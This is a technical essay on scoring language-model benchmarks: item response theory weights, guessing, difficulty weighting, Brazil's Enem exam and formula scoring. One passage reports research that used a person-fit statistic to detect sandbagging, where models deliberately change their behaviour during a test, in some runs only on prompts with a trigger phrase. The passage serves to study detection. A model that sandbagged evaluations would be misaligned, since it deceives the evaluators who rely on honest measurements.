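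More extreme weights lower the agreement. If 95 of 100 items have a weight of 1.25 and the other five, each solved by only one model in 30, have a weight of 30, v rises to 2.3 and the correlation falls to 0.91.

Weighted and unweighted scores can also disagree on a long test if the items measure more than one ability. Rozeboom's worst case depends on the strength of the second main pattern in the answers relative to the first. If the second is half as strong, the weights from the ten-item example could lower the correlation to 0.77, however many items the test has. The correlation falls that far only if the weights follow the second pattern. Difficulty weights could do so if a benchmark's easy items test arithmetic and its hard ones test proofs.

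Two scores can correlate very highly across a whole field of models and still rank the top models differently. *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models on Deterministic Programming Tasks* (Zhou, 2026) compared two ways of scoring 16 models on 100 programming problems. Each model attempted each problem five times under each of two prompt templates. One score was the share of attempts that succeeded, and the other was the share of problems that a model solved every time. The two scores had a correlation of 0.985 but ranked some closely matched models in opposite orders. Most of the correlation comes from the large differences between strong and weak models, which any sensible score will detect.

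### What failures on easy items reveal

In the Rasch example, missing the middle item was as informative as solving the hardest one, but surprise weighting barely penalises a miss on an easy item.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark it had built around failures of this kind. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 prompts in 20 categories, including arithmetic, following instructions and reading images. In one, the model must count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, each family built from a seed prompt. A seed had to test a single skill, be easy to explain, need no expert knowledge and make a failure by a leading model look absurd. At least one of five models also had to fail it at least once in four tries.

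Researchers scored 18 models on a reliability test in several ways. The top five got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single attempt, so that score barely separates them. The strictest score credits a family of prompts only if the model succeeds consistently across its variants and repeated attempts. On that score the same five models ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Much of the extra spread is arithmetic, since a model that succeeds 97% of the time would get four independent attempts right only 89% of the time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first and GPT-6.2 Sol second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

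These results are a good reason to keep easy items in a benchmark, but they give less support to counting every item equally. Requiring success every time penalises an occasional failure far more than a plain average does. Each seed for the exam also had to make one of five models fail, so although the prompts are easy for people, models' error rates on them are probably higher than on easy prompts picked at random. Two of the five models were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, which could slightly disadvantage these developers' newer models if they share the same weak spots.

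The failures also suggest that the exam measures more than one ability. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. A single scale does not describe a model well if it can prove theorems but miscounts mugs. If so, the Rasch argument no longer justifies adding visual and text items into one total, and separate scores would be more informative.

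### When nearly every item is easy

The main objection to equal weights concerns benchmarks on which the best models already solve almost everything. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which introduced Humanity's Last Exam, reports that models exceed 90% on popular benchmarks such as MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects. When models score that high, the differences between their unweighted totals can come mostly from slips on questions they can usually answer.

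Suppose a benchmark has 950 easy items and 50 hard ones. Two strong models each miss an average of 1% of the easy items, and the first solves 30 of the hard items while the second solves 27. The first should lead by three items. But the number of easy items each model misses varies from run to run, and the difference between the two models' misses has a standard deviation of about 4.3. Even if their results on the hard items never change, the second model will score higher in roughly one run in five.

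The Rasch model does not account for slips of this kind. It predicts that a model of ability 5 will miss an item of difficulty −1 only about once in 400 attempts, so a steady 1% slip rate violates its assumptions much as guessing does. Wrong answer keys add to the problem. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues found that widespread labelling errors can hide models' remaining failures. When a model scores 98% on a benchmark, a good part of the missing 2% may come from errors in the benchmark.

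Defenders of the plain total can reply that repeated runs average out the luck. Ten runs would cut the standard deviation in the example from 4.3 to about 1.4. Any lasting difference in slip rates would then be a real difference in reliability, which users have reason to care about. But measuring it precisely can take many runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues, in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, consider models that are right 99.9% or 99.999% of the time. The first fails 100 times as often, but standard methods need an impractical number of runs to confirm failure rates that low.

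Repeated runs also don't change the balance between easy and hard items. With 950 easy items and 50 hard ones, a difference of one percentage point in the slip rate on easy items changes the score by 9.5 items, as much as a difference of 19 points in the success rate on hard items.

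## The case for weighting by information instead of difficulty

When items differ in discrimination or test-takers can gain from guessing, the Rasch argument for equal weights no longer holds, and the weights should be unequal according to test theory. Under the 2PL and 3PL models, these weights depend on an item's discrimination and on how easy it is to guess. If two items are alike in both respects, a correct answer to the harder one never earns more credit.

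### The best weights without guessing

In the 2PL model, the chance of a correct answer is P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). As in the Rasch model, the ability estimate is the value of θ at which the likelihood peaks. The slope of the log-likelihood is zero there, which gives

Σ aᵢyᵢ = Σ aᵢPᵢ(θ)

The left side is the test-taker's weighted total, the sum of the discriminations aᵢ of the items they answered correctly. The right side is the average weighted total for test-takers of ability θ. Difficulty appears only on the right, inside P, and the right side is the same function of θ for everyone who takes the test. Two test-takers with equal weighted totals therefore get the same ability estimate, even if one solved harder items.

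The three-item test from the Rasch example shows what this does to scores. Its items had difficulties of −1, 0 and 2. One AI model solved the two easier items, and the other solved the easiest and the hardest. Their ability estimates depend on what the items are like:

| Properties of the items | Solved the two easier items | Solved the easiest and the hardest |
|---|---|---|
| All discriminations 1, no guessing | 1.24 | 1.24 |
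| Hardest item's discrimination raised to 1.5 | 1.18 | 1.88 |
| Hardest item's discrimination lowered to 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.28 |
| All discriminations 1, guessing parameter 0.25 | 1.00 | −0.34 |

The hardest item has the same difficulty in every row, but solving it is worth more than solving the middle item only if the hardest item discriminates better.

### The best weights with guessing

The last row of the table comes from the 3PL model, in which a correct answer may be a guess. For any IRT model, the slope of the log-likelihood is

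Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − Pᵢ), with w = P′ / (P(1 − P))

where P′ is the rate at which the chance of success rises with ability. The weight w is large when success depends strongly on ability and small when the result is mostly luck. For the 3PL curve, P′ = a(P − c)(1 − P)/(1 − c), and substituting this into the formula for w gives

w = a(P − c) / (P(1 − c))

If guessing is impossible, c is 0 and the weight is a, as in the 2PL model. Otherwise the best weight also depends on P, so it differs from one test-taker to the next. The table below gives the weights for items with a discrimination of 1 and a guessing parameter of 0.25.

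| Test-taker's ability | Item of difficulty −2 | Item of difficulty 0 | Item of difficulty 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

For a test-taker of ability 0, the hard item counts about a third as much as the easy one. If all the models in a comparison had an ability of 0, 91% of them would solve the easy item and 34% the hard one, so difficulty weighting by the inverse of the solve rate would instead give the hard item 2.7 times as much credit as the easy one.

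If a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses, the weight w is the item's discrimination multiplied by the share of correct answers that come from knowledge. At ability 0, a test-taker knows the answer to the hard item 12% of the time and guesses it correctly another 22% of the time. Only 35% of the correct answers come from knowledge, and since the item's discrimination is 1, its weight is 0.35.

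These weights are best only at a particular ability, and nobody knows a test-taker's ability in advance. Software therefore starts with a provisional estimate of ability, calculates the weights, updates the estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. A leaderboard that scored models this way could not publish a fixed list of points per question, because a correct answer to a hard question would be worth fewer points to a weak model than to a strong one.

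### Information and slips

An item's information equals w²P(1 − P), where w is its weight. Without guessing, items of difficulty −2 and 2 each have an information of 0.105 for a test-taker of ability 0, and an item of difficulty 0 has 0.25. With a guessing parameter of 0.25, these figures fall to 0.076 for the easy item, 0.15 for the middle one and 0.028 for the hard one. A benchmark would need more than five of the hard items to provide as much information about that test-taker as one middle item.

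An item can discriminate sharply and still carry almost no information about the models under comparison. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, used IRT to pick the 400 most discriminating of 41,871 benchmark items. Those items separated the strong models in the study from the weak ones, but the strong models got practically identical scores.

Like the Rasch model, the 3PL model doesn't allow for strong models' slips on easy items. The 4PL model caps the chance of success below 100%, which changes the weights. Suppose the cap is 99%, the guessing parameter is 0.25, the discrimination is 1 and an AI model has an ability of 3. An item of difficulty −2 then has a weight of 0.33, compared with 0.79 for an item of difficulty 3 and 0.16 for one of difficulty 6. The possibility of slips lowers the weight of items that are far too easy for the AI model, as guessing does for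 items that are far too hard.

This partly supports difficulty weighting on benchmarks where the best models already solve nearly everything. On those benchmarks, harder items deserve more weight, up to about the level of the models being compared. Beyond that level, items that a model can guess deserve less weight as they get harder.

### Brazil's national exam

Brazil has used the 3PL model for years to score the Enem, an exam that students take at the end of secondary school to apply to university. Inep, the government institute that runs the exam, gives each candidate a separate score in each of four subject areas, which have 45 multiple-choice items each. A score of 500 is the average of the reference group, the 2009 school leavers, and 100 points is their standard deviation. The exam still used IRT scoring in 2025 (Itabira Online, 2025).

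Inep's guide for candidates, *Entenda a sua nota no Enem* (2012), compares two people who each answer five of ten items correctly. One solves the five easiest and scores 480. The other solves the five hardest and scores 310, 1.7 standard deviations lower. According to Inep, complex skills build on simpler ones, so someone who really could solve the hard items would have solved the easy ones too. Under the weights above, missing easy items lowers the ability estimate, and correct answers on hard items count for little when that estimate is low.

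Candidates easily misread this rule. In A Gazeta do Acre's *Entenda o cálculo das notas do Enem 2024* (2024), the head of a school in Brasília says that a candidate who solves a hard item but misses an easy one gains no points for the hard one. According to Inep's guide, however, a correct answer always raises the score, though by less if it does not fit the rest of the candidate's answers. The formula is consistent with this, since w is positive whenever ability affects the chance of success. Inep researcher Alexandre Jaloto told Correio Braziliense (2023) that a blank counts the same as a wrong answer, and he advised against leaving any. The Enem therefore reduces the value of lucky guesses without discouraging candidates from guessing.

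The guide also states that, among candidates with the same number of correct answers, the one with the most coherent pattern of answers gets the highest score. This need not hold if the hard items discriminate much better than the easy ones. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, describe two language models that each got 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. They also used the 3PL model, but the language model that did better on the harder items got the higher ability estimate, 1.2 against 0.6, which they explain by those items discriminating better. Scoring by information can therefore favour either easy or hard items, depending on their estimated properties.

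### Objections to scoring by pattern

Scores that depend on the whole pattern of answers are hard for candidates to check. Inep's technical note *Procedimento de cálculo das notas do Enem* (2011) rejects the idea that publishing the items' "weights" would let people reproduce their scores by simple addition, and concedes that the calculation requires advanced statistics and special software. To guard against errors, three groups of specialists calculate every score separately, and Inep publishes the results only if all three agree. Public doubts persisted. Cordeiro (2014) writes in *Sobre a inadequação da metodologia de cálculo das notas do Sisu* that people have pointed to the adoption of IRT as the main source of questions about Enem scores.

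A more basic complaint is that pattern scoring can misjudge individual candidates. It uses the rest of someone's answers to estimate how likely a correct answer is to be a guess, so a candidate who learned an advanced topic well but slipped on some basic items gets the same discount as one who guessed. If the model fits, the discount is right on average. Inep replies that candidates with identical answers always get identical scores, and that IRT measures knowledge more fairly than the percentage of correct answers does.

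This complaint has less force for AI benchmarks in that an evaluator can run the same model on the same item many times and see whether it keeps succeeding. But it also has more force, because an odd pattern of answers is weaker evidence of guessing for a model than for a person. Inep distrusts a candidate who solves only hard items because people usually learn simple skills before complex ones. Language models are less predictable, and Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that even leading ones sometimes fail prompts that people find easy.

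### Flagging improbable patterns

An evaluator who doesn't want to discount odd patterns can still detect them with a person-fit statistic, which measures how unusual someone's answers are for their estimated ability. A common one is l_z. It starts from the log-likelihood of the answers:

l = Σ [yᵢ ln Pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − Pᵢ)]

It then subtracts the average l for test-takers of that ability and divides by the standard deviation. A value near zero is typical, and a strongly negative value means the answers are improbable.

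Suppose a test has five items of difficulty −2 and five of difficulty 2, all with a discrimination of 1 and no guessing. Anyone who solves exactly five items gets an ability estimate of 0. Solving the five easy items gives an l_z of 1.2, and solving four easy items and one hard one gives −0.8, which is unremarkable. Solving only the five hard items gives −8.6.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used l_z to look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately changes its behaviour during a test. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then had them answer 196 prompts from the safety benchmark HarmBench. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, l_z flagged 90% of runs when the instruction applied only to the category of harm on which a model was weakest, and 97% when it applied only to prompts with a trigger phrase. But it flagged 35%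 when models were cautious on every prompt, because a consistent change in behaviour looks much like a different level of ability.

Person-fit statistics offer a compromise between the plain total and full pattern scoring. A leaderboard could keep a simple score and use these statistics to flag models with improbable answers for a closer look. The statistics do not identify the cause, which could be guessing, memorised answers, careless slips or an unusual mix of real skills.

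### Which IRT model fits language models

Information weights are only as good as the IRT model behind them, and three recent studies compared the options on language models' results.

The evidence that items differ in discrimination is strong and extends beyond Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' safety benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues tested 12 language models on 11 benchmarks and found that two of the three hardest, the science benchmarks GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA, had the lowest average discrimination. The average GPQA Diamond item was harder than the average item from the mathematics benchmark MATH but would carry only 54% of its weight. Within benchmarks, very easy and very hard items both tended to discriminate poorly.

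It is less clear that anyone can estimate these differences well enough to use them as weights. Statisticians often compare models with AIC and BIC, which both reward a close fit and penalize extra parameters. The AIC penalty is 2 points per parameter, while the BIC penalty grows with the sample and is 5.1 points with about 170 language models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the 2PL model had the better AIC on all eight benchmarks, but the Rasch model had the better BIC on seven. They attribute the BIC result to the large penalty for hundreds of extra parameters and don't take it as evidence that items discriminate equally, which is reasonable. The disagreement is still a reason for caution in scoring, because weighting items by noisy estimates of real differences can be worse than weighting them equally.

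Zhou and colleagues' predictions support the same conclusion. They fitted IRT models to part of the data and predicted whether each language model would solve items in the rest. With the standard maximum-likelihood method, the Rasch, 2PL, 3PL and 4PL models all predicted about 72% of results correctly. With the researchers' own neural-network method, the figures were 79.5%, 75.6%, 79.7% and 80.0%, so the 4PL model beat Rasch, the simplest, by only half a percentage point.

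Adding a guessing parameter produces mixed results too. Li and colleagues fitted models to the results of more than 3,000 language models on five benchmarks. They then gave each language model a short adaptive test, which picks each item based on earlier answers, and checked how closely the ability estimate matched the one from the full set of items. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the 3PL model did better at every setting. At the strictest setting, its average error was 0.064, compared with 0.078 for the 2PL model. On WinoGrande, the 2PL model had a smaller error at that setting, 0.121 compared with 0.155, but its test used 198 items instead of 70. Results on the other benchmarks were also mixed.

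These tests show how well a short test reproduces a longer one under the same IRT model, but they don't show which IRT model is true. Li and colleagues had also removed items that nearly all language models solved and items on which success was barely related to the total score. Real benchmarks contain such items, and an IRT model would probably fit them less well.

In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, the 3PL model improved AIC only on HarmBench, where a language model judged whether each reply was safe. The researchers suggest that lenient judging of some items may have acted like a guessing floor. The 4PL model never had the better AIC or BIC. On several benchmarks its calculated likelihood was lower than the 3PL model's. A correct maximum-likelihood fit cannot produce this result, because the 3PL is a special case of the 4PL. The fitting software, which had to estimate up to about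 5,000 parameters from some 170 sets of answers, had failed to find the best values.

### What the guessing parameter measures

In a human exam, a guessing parameter of about 0.25 on a four-option question reflects random guessing. For language models, Li and colleagues warn that it may instead reflect a preference for certain answer options, the prompt format, memorised answers or learned shortcuts.

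Zhou and colleagues' estimates support this. The average guessing parameter was 0.24 on MMLU and 0.15 on GPQA Diamond, both multiple-choice tests. It was 0.15 on the school mathematics set GSM8K and 0.16 on the coding test HumanEval, where a blind guess would almost never succeed. The similarity between GPQA Diamond and GSM8K makes it doubtful that the parameter measures guessing in the ordinary sense.

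Zhou and colleagues treat unusually high values as a possible sign that a question was in the models' training data. One four-option question, on the psychologist Wilder Penfield's memory studies, had an estimate of 0.75, and its content is publicly available online. But only four of the 12 language models were deliberately chosen as weak, and the estimate would also be high if most of those four knew the answer. A lower weight is appropriate if the models memorised the question, since a correct answer then shows little ability, but it penalises weak models for knowledge if they really know a widely taught fact.

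The guessing parameter is hard to estimate because it is the height of the item response curve far below the item's difficulty, where only models much too weak for the item provide direct evidence. If 20 such models attempt an item whose true guessing rate is 25%, the observed rate has a standard error of almost 10 percentage points. With four models the standard error is 22 points, and with 1,000 it is 1.4. The problem is worse for easy items, because there may be no models weak enough.

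Different parameters can also produce almost the same curve over the range where there are data. For example, an item with a difficulty of 0, a discrimination of 1 and a guessing parameter of 0.25 has nearly the same curve as a 2PL item with a difficulty of −0.57 and a discrimination of 0.88 at abilities of 0 and above, where their chances of success differ by less than one percentage point. The curves separate only among weak models, so data from strong models can't show which is right. At an ability of −3, the chance of success is 29% on the first curve and 11% on the second.

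The two descriptions imply different weights for a correct answer from that weak model, 0.17 for the 3PL item and 0.88 for the 2PL item. The discount for guessing is therefore least certain for the weak models it affects most. Adding very weak models to the sample does not fully solve the problem. Li and colleagues left out the lowest-scoring 0.1% because their near-zero results made the 3PL estimates unstable.

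### More than one ability

All these weights assume that a single ability explains success on every item, which can be a reasonable approximation within one benchmark. Li and colleagues checked whether pairs of items remained correlated after accounting for ability, which would suggest that the items shared some other skill. In each benchmark, about 2% of pairs or fewer exceeded a common threshold for concern.

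The assumption can fail badly across benchmarks. In September 2026 the research institute Ai2 released *BenchMIRT*, a method that fits an IRT model with several abilities at once. Ai2 applied it to 100 language models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions without specifying what each benchmark was meant to measure. It found two main abilities, which it identified as safety and general reasoning, and found the same two when it repeated the analysis.

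Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias that researchers usually count as a safety benchmark, tracked general reasoning much more closely than safety. Language models with stronger reasoning scored lower on WMDP, the reverse of the pattern on most tests, because it counts a failure to supply dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity as the right response.

Fitting a single ability scale to such a mixture can give some items negative weights. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted one ability to all eight of their safety benchmarks, items from HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, were strongly positively related to it. Items from OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, were negatively related. The 2PL formula would give these items negative weights, so correctly answering a harmless request would lower a model's score. In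 the same study's analysis of whole-benchmark scores, one factor explained 47% of the variation between language models and three explained 77%.

The problem is subtler when the abilities are positively related. Discrimination measures how closely an item follows the main pattern in the results, so a well-made item on a skill that few other items test can get a low discrimination and little weight. Weighting by information would then further favour the skills the benchmark already tests most. The main pattern may not even reflect a skill. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in Open LLM Leaderboard results appeared to be a proxy for model size. If so, the highest weights would go to the items that best separate large models from small ones.

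An IRT model with several abilities avoids this by giving each item a separate discrimination for each ability, but it produces several scores for every language model. To combine them into one ranking, someone has to decide how much each ability matters, and test theory has no formula for that.

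## How many correct answers on hard items are guesses

Unlike difficulty weighting, scoring by information gives less credit for correct answers that may be guesses. Whether difficulty weighting should do the same depends on how many correct answers on hard items are lucky guesses. The simplest estimate assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly.

### The lucky share

Let p be the chance that a test-taker knows the answer and c the chance that a blind guess succeeds. The test-taker guesses only when it doesn't know, so it gets a lucky correct answer with probability c(1 − p). Its accuracy is p + c(1 − p), and the share of its correct answers that are lucky is

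c(1 − p) / (p + c(1 − p))

| Chance of knowing the answer | Four options | Ten options | Open answer, guessable 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 20% | 9% | 1% |
| 5% | 83% | 66% | 16% |

A model that has a 5% chance of knowing the answer to each four-option question, and otherwise guesses at random, gets 29% right, and about five in six of those correct answers are guesses. With ten options, about two in three are still guesses. If a stronger model has a 50% chance of knowing the answers to the same four-option questions, only a fifth of its correct answers are guesses, so guessing distorts the scores of weak models on hard items far more than those of strong ones.

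### What difficulty weights do to it

Suppose a test has 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones, all with four options. A model has a 90% chance of knowing each easy answer and a 5% chance of knowing each hard one, and it guesses at random when it doesn't know. On average it gets about 80 questions right, and 8% of those are lucky guesses. If other models perform the same way, weighting each question by the inverse of its solve rate gives easy questions a weight of 1.1 and hard ones 3.5, and lucky guesses then make up 19% of the model's score. If experts instead make each hard question worth ten easy ones, lucky guesses make up 38%.

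Suppose the 20 hard questions instead ask for open answers that a guess gets right 1% of the time. The lucky share is then only 3% on the plain count and 5% under the inverse solve rate, even though each hard question now has a weight of almost 17. So the objection about lucky guesses applies mainly to weighting hard multiple-choice questions.

Weights based on solve rates also give some protection against guessing that weights set by experts lack. If every model guesses blindly on a four-option question, about a quarter of them get it right, so the question has a weight of about 4 under the inverse solve rate and earns 2 bits under surprise weighting. An open question that one model in 30 solves gets a weight of 30, or 4.9 bits. In a benchmark that mixes the two formats, these schemes therefore favour questions that are hard to guess.

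The safeguard fails when models do worse than blind guessing, which can happen if one wrong option is especially plausible. A four-option question can then get a weight far above 4, and a model that picks at random is more likely to earn that weight than one that tends to choose the plausible wrong option.

### A small model that outranks a more accurate one

This possibility matters for a result that Zhang and colleagues present as a strength of EIP. Qwen2-0.5B ranks above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, which is more accurate overall, because it does better on hard questions (5.5% against 2.4%).

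The paper's text describes these percentages as the share of hard questions that each model got right, but the figure captions indicate that they are the share of each model's correct answers that were on hard questions. The numbers for Llama-3.2-1B support the captions. The text gives this model 15.6% on hard questions and 61.5% on easy ones, but its overall accuracy is only 10.2%, which would be impossible if it had solved at least 15.6% of the questions at every difficulty level.

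If the percentages mean what the captions say, Qwen2-0.5B got about 395 hard questions right (5.5% of its roughly 7,180 correct answers) and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite about 260 (2.4% of roughly 10,840). Qwen2-0.5B still did better, but by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2.3.

The same confusion affects the paper's conclusion about the Llama models. The paper rates the largest, with 8 billion parameters, as slightly worse on hard questions than the two smaller ones, because its figure is 11.1% and theirs are above 15%. Taken as shares of each model's correct answers, these percentages work out to about 2,000 hard questions solved by the largest model and fewer than 600 by Llama-3.2-1B. A high share can even be a sign of guessing, because a blind guesser is right as often on hard questions as on easy ones.

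Models could have gotten many answers right by guessing. HellaSwag, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, which are normally multiple-choice, make up about 64% of the 35,550 questions. A model that picked options at random on those three sets and got everything else wrong would score about 11% overall, more than half of Qwen2-0.5B's score of 20.2%.

But luck alone does not explain the reversal. If both models had guessed at random on nearly the same hard questions, the difference between their totals would have a standard deviation of about 25, but the actual difference is about 135. Whatever DeepSeek-Chat-Lite knew should also have raised its score. Either Qwen2-0.5B was better at some hard questions, or something made DeepSeek-Chat-Lite do worse than guessing.

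A tempting wrong option could make a stronger model do worse than random guessing. Suppose the model knows the answer to a four-option question 10% of the time. When it doesn't, it picks the tempting option 80% of the time and otherwise picks evenly among the other three. It gets the question right 16% of the time, compared with 25% for a model that picks at random. EIP is likely to give such a question a high difficulty score, because it gives the most weight to failures by strong models. A question with a wrong answer key can produce the same pattern.

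The answer format is another possible cause. The prompts told models to put the letter of the chosen option in a box, so a model that worked out the right value but wrote the number instead was wrong under those rules. Llama-3.2-1B scored slightly below the 11% expected from random picking, so at least one model seems to have lost credit in this or a similar way. A model that sometimes doesn't choose an option also misses some answers it would have gotten right by guessing.

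EIP changes the ranking of the 30 models most among the weakest. Models moved by an average of 1.0 place among the ten most accurate, 1.4 among the next ten and 2.4 among the last ten. Guessing would produce this pattern, since lucky guesses make up the largest share of weak models' correct answers, but so would real strengths on hard questions that a plain average hides.

Seeing each model's answer to each question would go a long way towards explaining Qwen2-0.5B's extra successes. If they are on MATH and GSM8k, which ask for open answers, they probably reflect skill. If they are on the multiple-choice sets, DeepSeek-Chat-Lite's mistakes would help explain them. Its wrong answers should cluster on one option if the questions are traps, and many of its answers should be missing or in the wrong form if the format caused the mistakes.

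Asking Qwen2-0.5B the hard questions again with the options reordered would test whether it knew the answers or guessed. If it knew them, it should get most of its 395 right again. With blind guessing, it would get about 100 of them right again if they all had four options and about 40 if they all had ten. Rerunning the original prompts would reveal little, because Zhang and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes the model choose its most likely next word every time and so largely repeat its first answers.

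### How language models guess

The formula assumes blind guesses, but options often contain clues. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On held-out questions, it got 87% right on HellaSwag and 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%. It got 41% on MMLU-Pro, which extends MMLU's four options to ten, so chance is 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote MMLU-Pro's additional wrong options, which seem easy to tell apart from the correct ones.

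Even without this training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. If c, the chance of guessing correctly, is 0.23 instead of 0.10, the share of correct answers that are lucky rises from 66% to 81% for a model with a 5% chance of knowing the answer. That is almost the same as with four options and blind guessing. By that estimate, going from four options to ten did very little to reduce lucky answers.

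A model that answers correctly without seeing the question is not always guessing. If the options are complete statements, it may know which one is true. Chandak and colleagues also point out that a model does not necessarily use shortcuts in the options when it can see the question. Memorisation does not seem to be the main cause of success without the question. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal multiple-choice questions, cites an earlier experiment in which models saw only the options and, in 11 of 12 cases, beat a baseline that always gives the most common answer. The researchers who ran that experiment found no evidence that memorisation explained the result.

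Difficulty weighting could raise or lower the credit for such questions. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice benchmarks, reports that models are much more accurate on questions they can answer from the options alone. Those questions would look easy and get little weight. But on questions where the toolkit detected an actual shortcut, accuracy was about the same as on the others or slightly lower, so weighting would leave their credit about the same or raise it slightly.

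A model that prefers certain answer positions guesses less randomly. If it always picks the first option when it doesn't know the answer, it is right whenever the correct answer is listed first and wrong otherwise. Over many four-option questions with the correct answers spread evenly across positions, it still gets about a quarter right. Repeating a question with the options in the same order would make its lucky answers look like reliable knowledge.

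Removing the answer choices is another way to measure how much they help. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares twelve language models on 2,576 medical questions with and without the choices, and accuracy was 31.3 percentage points lower without them. Blind guessing among four options can add at most 25 points, even for a model that knows nothing, so it cannot explain the whole drop. The choices may also have let models recognise an answer they could not recall or rule out wrong ones, and open answers may have been graded more strictly.

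In the same experiment, the larger model from each of six developers led the smaller one by 13.4 points without the answer choices but by only 10.1 points with them. In the know-or-guess model, guessing multiplies every gap in knowledge by 1 − c, because the weaker model has more questions left to guess on. With four choices, a 13.4-point gap would shrink to 10.05 points, almost exactly the observed 10.1. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the know-or-guess model cannot account for the full drop in accuracy without the choices.

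Many correct choices come from models that cannot produce the answer. Chandak and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B the Level 5 problems from MATH both as open questions and in a multiple-choice version. Agreement between the two sets of results was only 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the correct option but got the open question wrong. Difficulty weighting would give hard problems like these more weight, and most of the errors that the multiple-choice format introduces raise the model's score.

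A model can succeed inconsistently without guessing. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) ran four language models 50 times on every prompt in four benchmarks. On GSM8K, most prompts had success rates near 0% or 100%. On MMLU-Pro, MuSR and IFEval, many had rates in between, and the researchers describe the models as resembling random samplers on such tasks. But IFEval tests whether a model follows detailed instructions about its output, so a blind guess would almost never pass. A model that passes an IFEval prompt in 15 of 50 runs can follow the instructions, but not reliably, and the know-or-guess model does not account for this.

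### Ways to make luck rarer

Open answers remove most of the guessing problem. In what Chandak and colleagues call answer matching, a model answers the question without seeing any options, and a second model checks the response against a reference answer. On the MATH problems, a checker with only 1.7 billion parameters had an agreement of 0.97 with a rule-based grader. According to the researchers, the method costs no more than multiple choice, and it changed the rankings of several models significantly. This effect of format alone suggests that some disputes about difficulty weights are really about the use of answer options.

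Answer matching does not suit every question. "Which of the following is true?" has no single answer without the options, so benchmark builders have to rewrite or drop such items. Open answers can also be easy to guess. A question whose answer must be a whole number from 1 to 10 has the same share of lucky correct answers as one with ten options. A grader that checks only the final answer also accepts a correct number reached by faulty reasoning.

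Requiring a model to answer a question correctly on every repeated run reduces the share of its correct answers that are lucky guesses. Averaging the runs makes the score steadier but leaves that share unchanged, because a blind guesser still gets a quarter of four-option questions right on average. If a model has a 5% chance of knowing the answer to a four-option question and otherwise guesses, requiring success on every run lowers the share from 83% with one run to 23% with three and 2% with five.

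Those figures assume that each guess is independent, so the evaluator should shuffle the options between runs. A strict rule also penalises real but unreliable abilities, like those in the *Beyond the Singular* experiment, as it does with Humanity's First Exam.

More options can help if the wrong ones are plausible. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) proposes pooling the answers to many questions and having the model match each question to an answer in the pool. If 20 four-option questions share a pool of 80 answers, a blind guess has a 1 in 80 chance of being right. For a model with a 5% chance of knowing the answer, the share of correct answers that are guesses then falls to 19%. The share would be higher if the questions covered different subjects, because a model can see that the name of a drug does not answer a question about a treaty.

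The evaluator can also use the pool to measure guessing directly, by deleting the correct answers to some questions and letting the model respond "none" without telling it how many answers are missing. The false-answer rate is the share of questions with deleted answers that the model answers anyway. The evaluator also records how often the model responds "none" when the correct answer is still there, since a model that always responded "none" would have a false-answer rate of zero.

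## Whether penalties for wrong answers remove the reward for guessing

The standard remedy for guessing on exams is formula scoring, which sets a candidate's score at

FS = R − W / (k − 1)

where R is the number of right answers, W is the number of wrong ones and k is the number of options per item. Blanks neither add nor subtract. With four options a wrong answer costs a third of a point, so a candidate who guesses blindly on 40 items gets about 10 right and 30 wrong, and scores zero on average.

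The formula rests on the know-or-guess model, which leaves out partial knowledge. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, gives the example of someone who can rule out one of four options on each of 15 items. Guessing among the remaining three yields, on average, 5 right answers and 10 wrong ones, a gain of 1⅔ points after the penalty. Exam instructions therefore usually tell candidates to guess whenever they can rule out an option and to leave an item blank only when they have no idea.

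Formula scoring doesn't change the ranking if every model answers every item. With N items of k options each, the score is then (kR − N)/(k − 1), which rises linearly with R, the number of right answers. A penalty can therefore change the ranking only if it changes which items models answer.

### The dispute among test theorists

Frederic Lord made the best-known case for formula scoring in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring* (Lord, 1974). He called the know-or-guess assumption "usually totally implausible" and replaced it with a weaker one, that the items a candidate leaves blank under formula scoring are exactly those on which they would otherwise have guessed at random. If there are 12 such items with four options each, the guesses add 3 points on average under number-right scoring, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Under formula scoring the blanks add nothing, so the score has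 less noise and estimates ability better.

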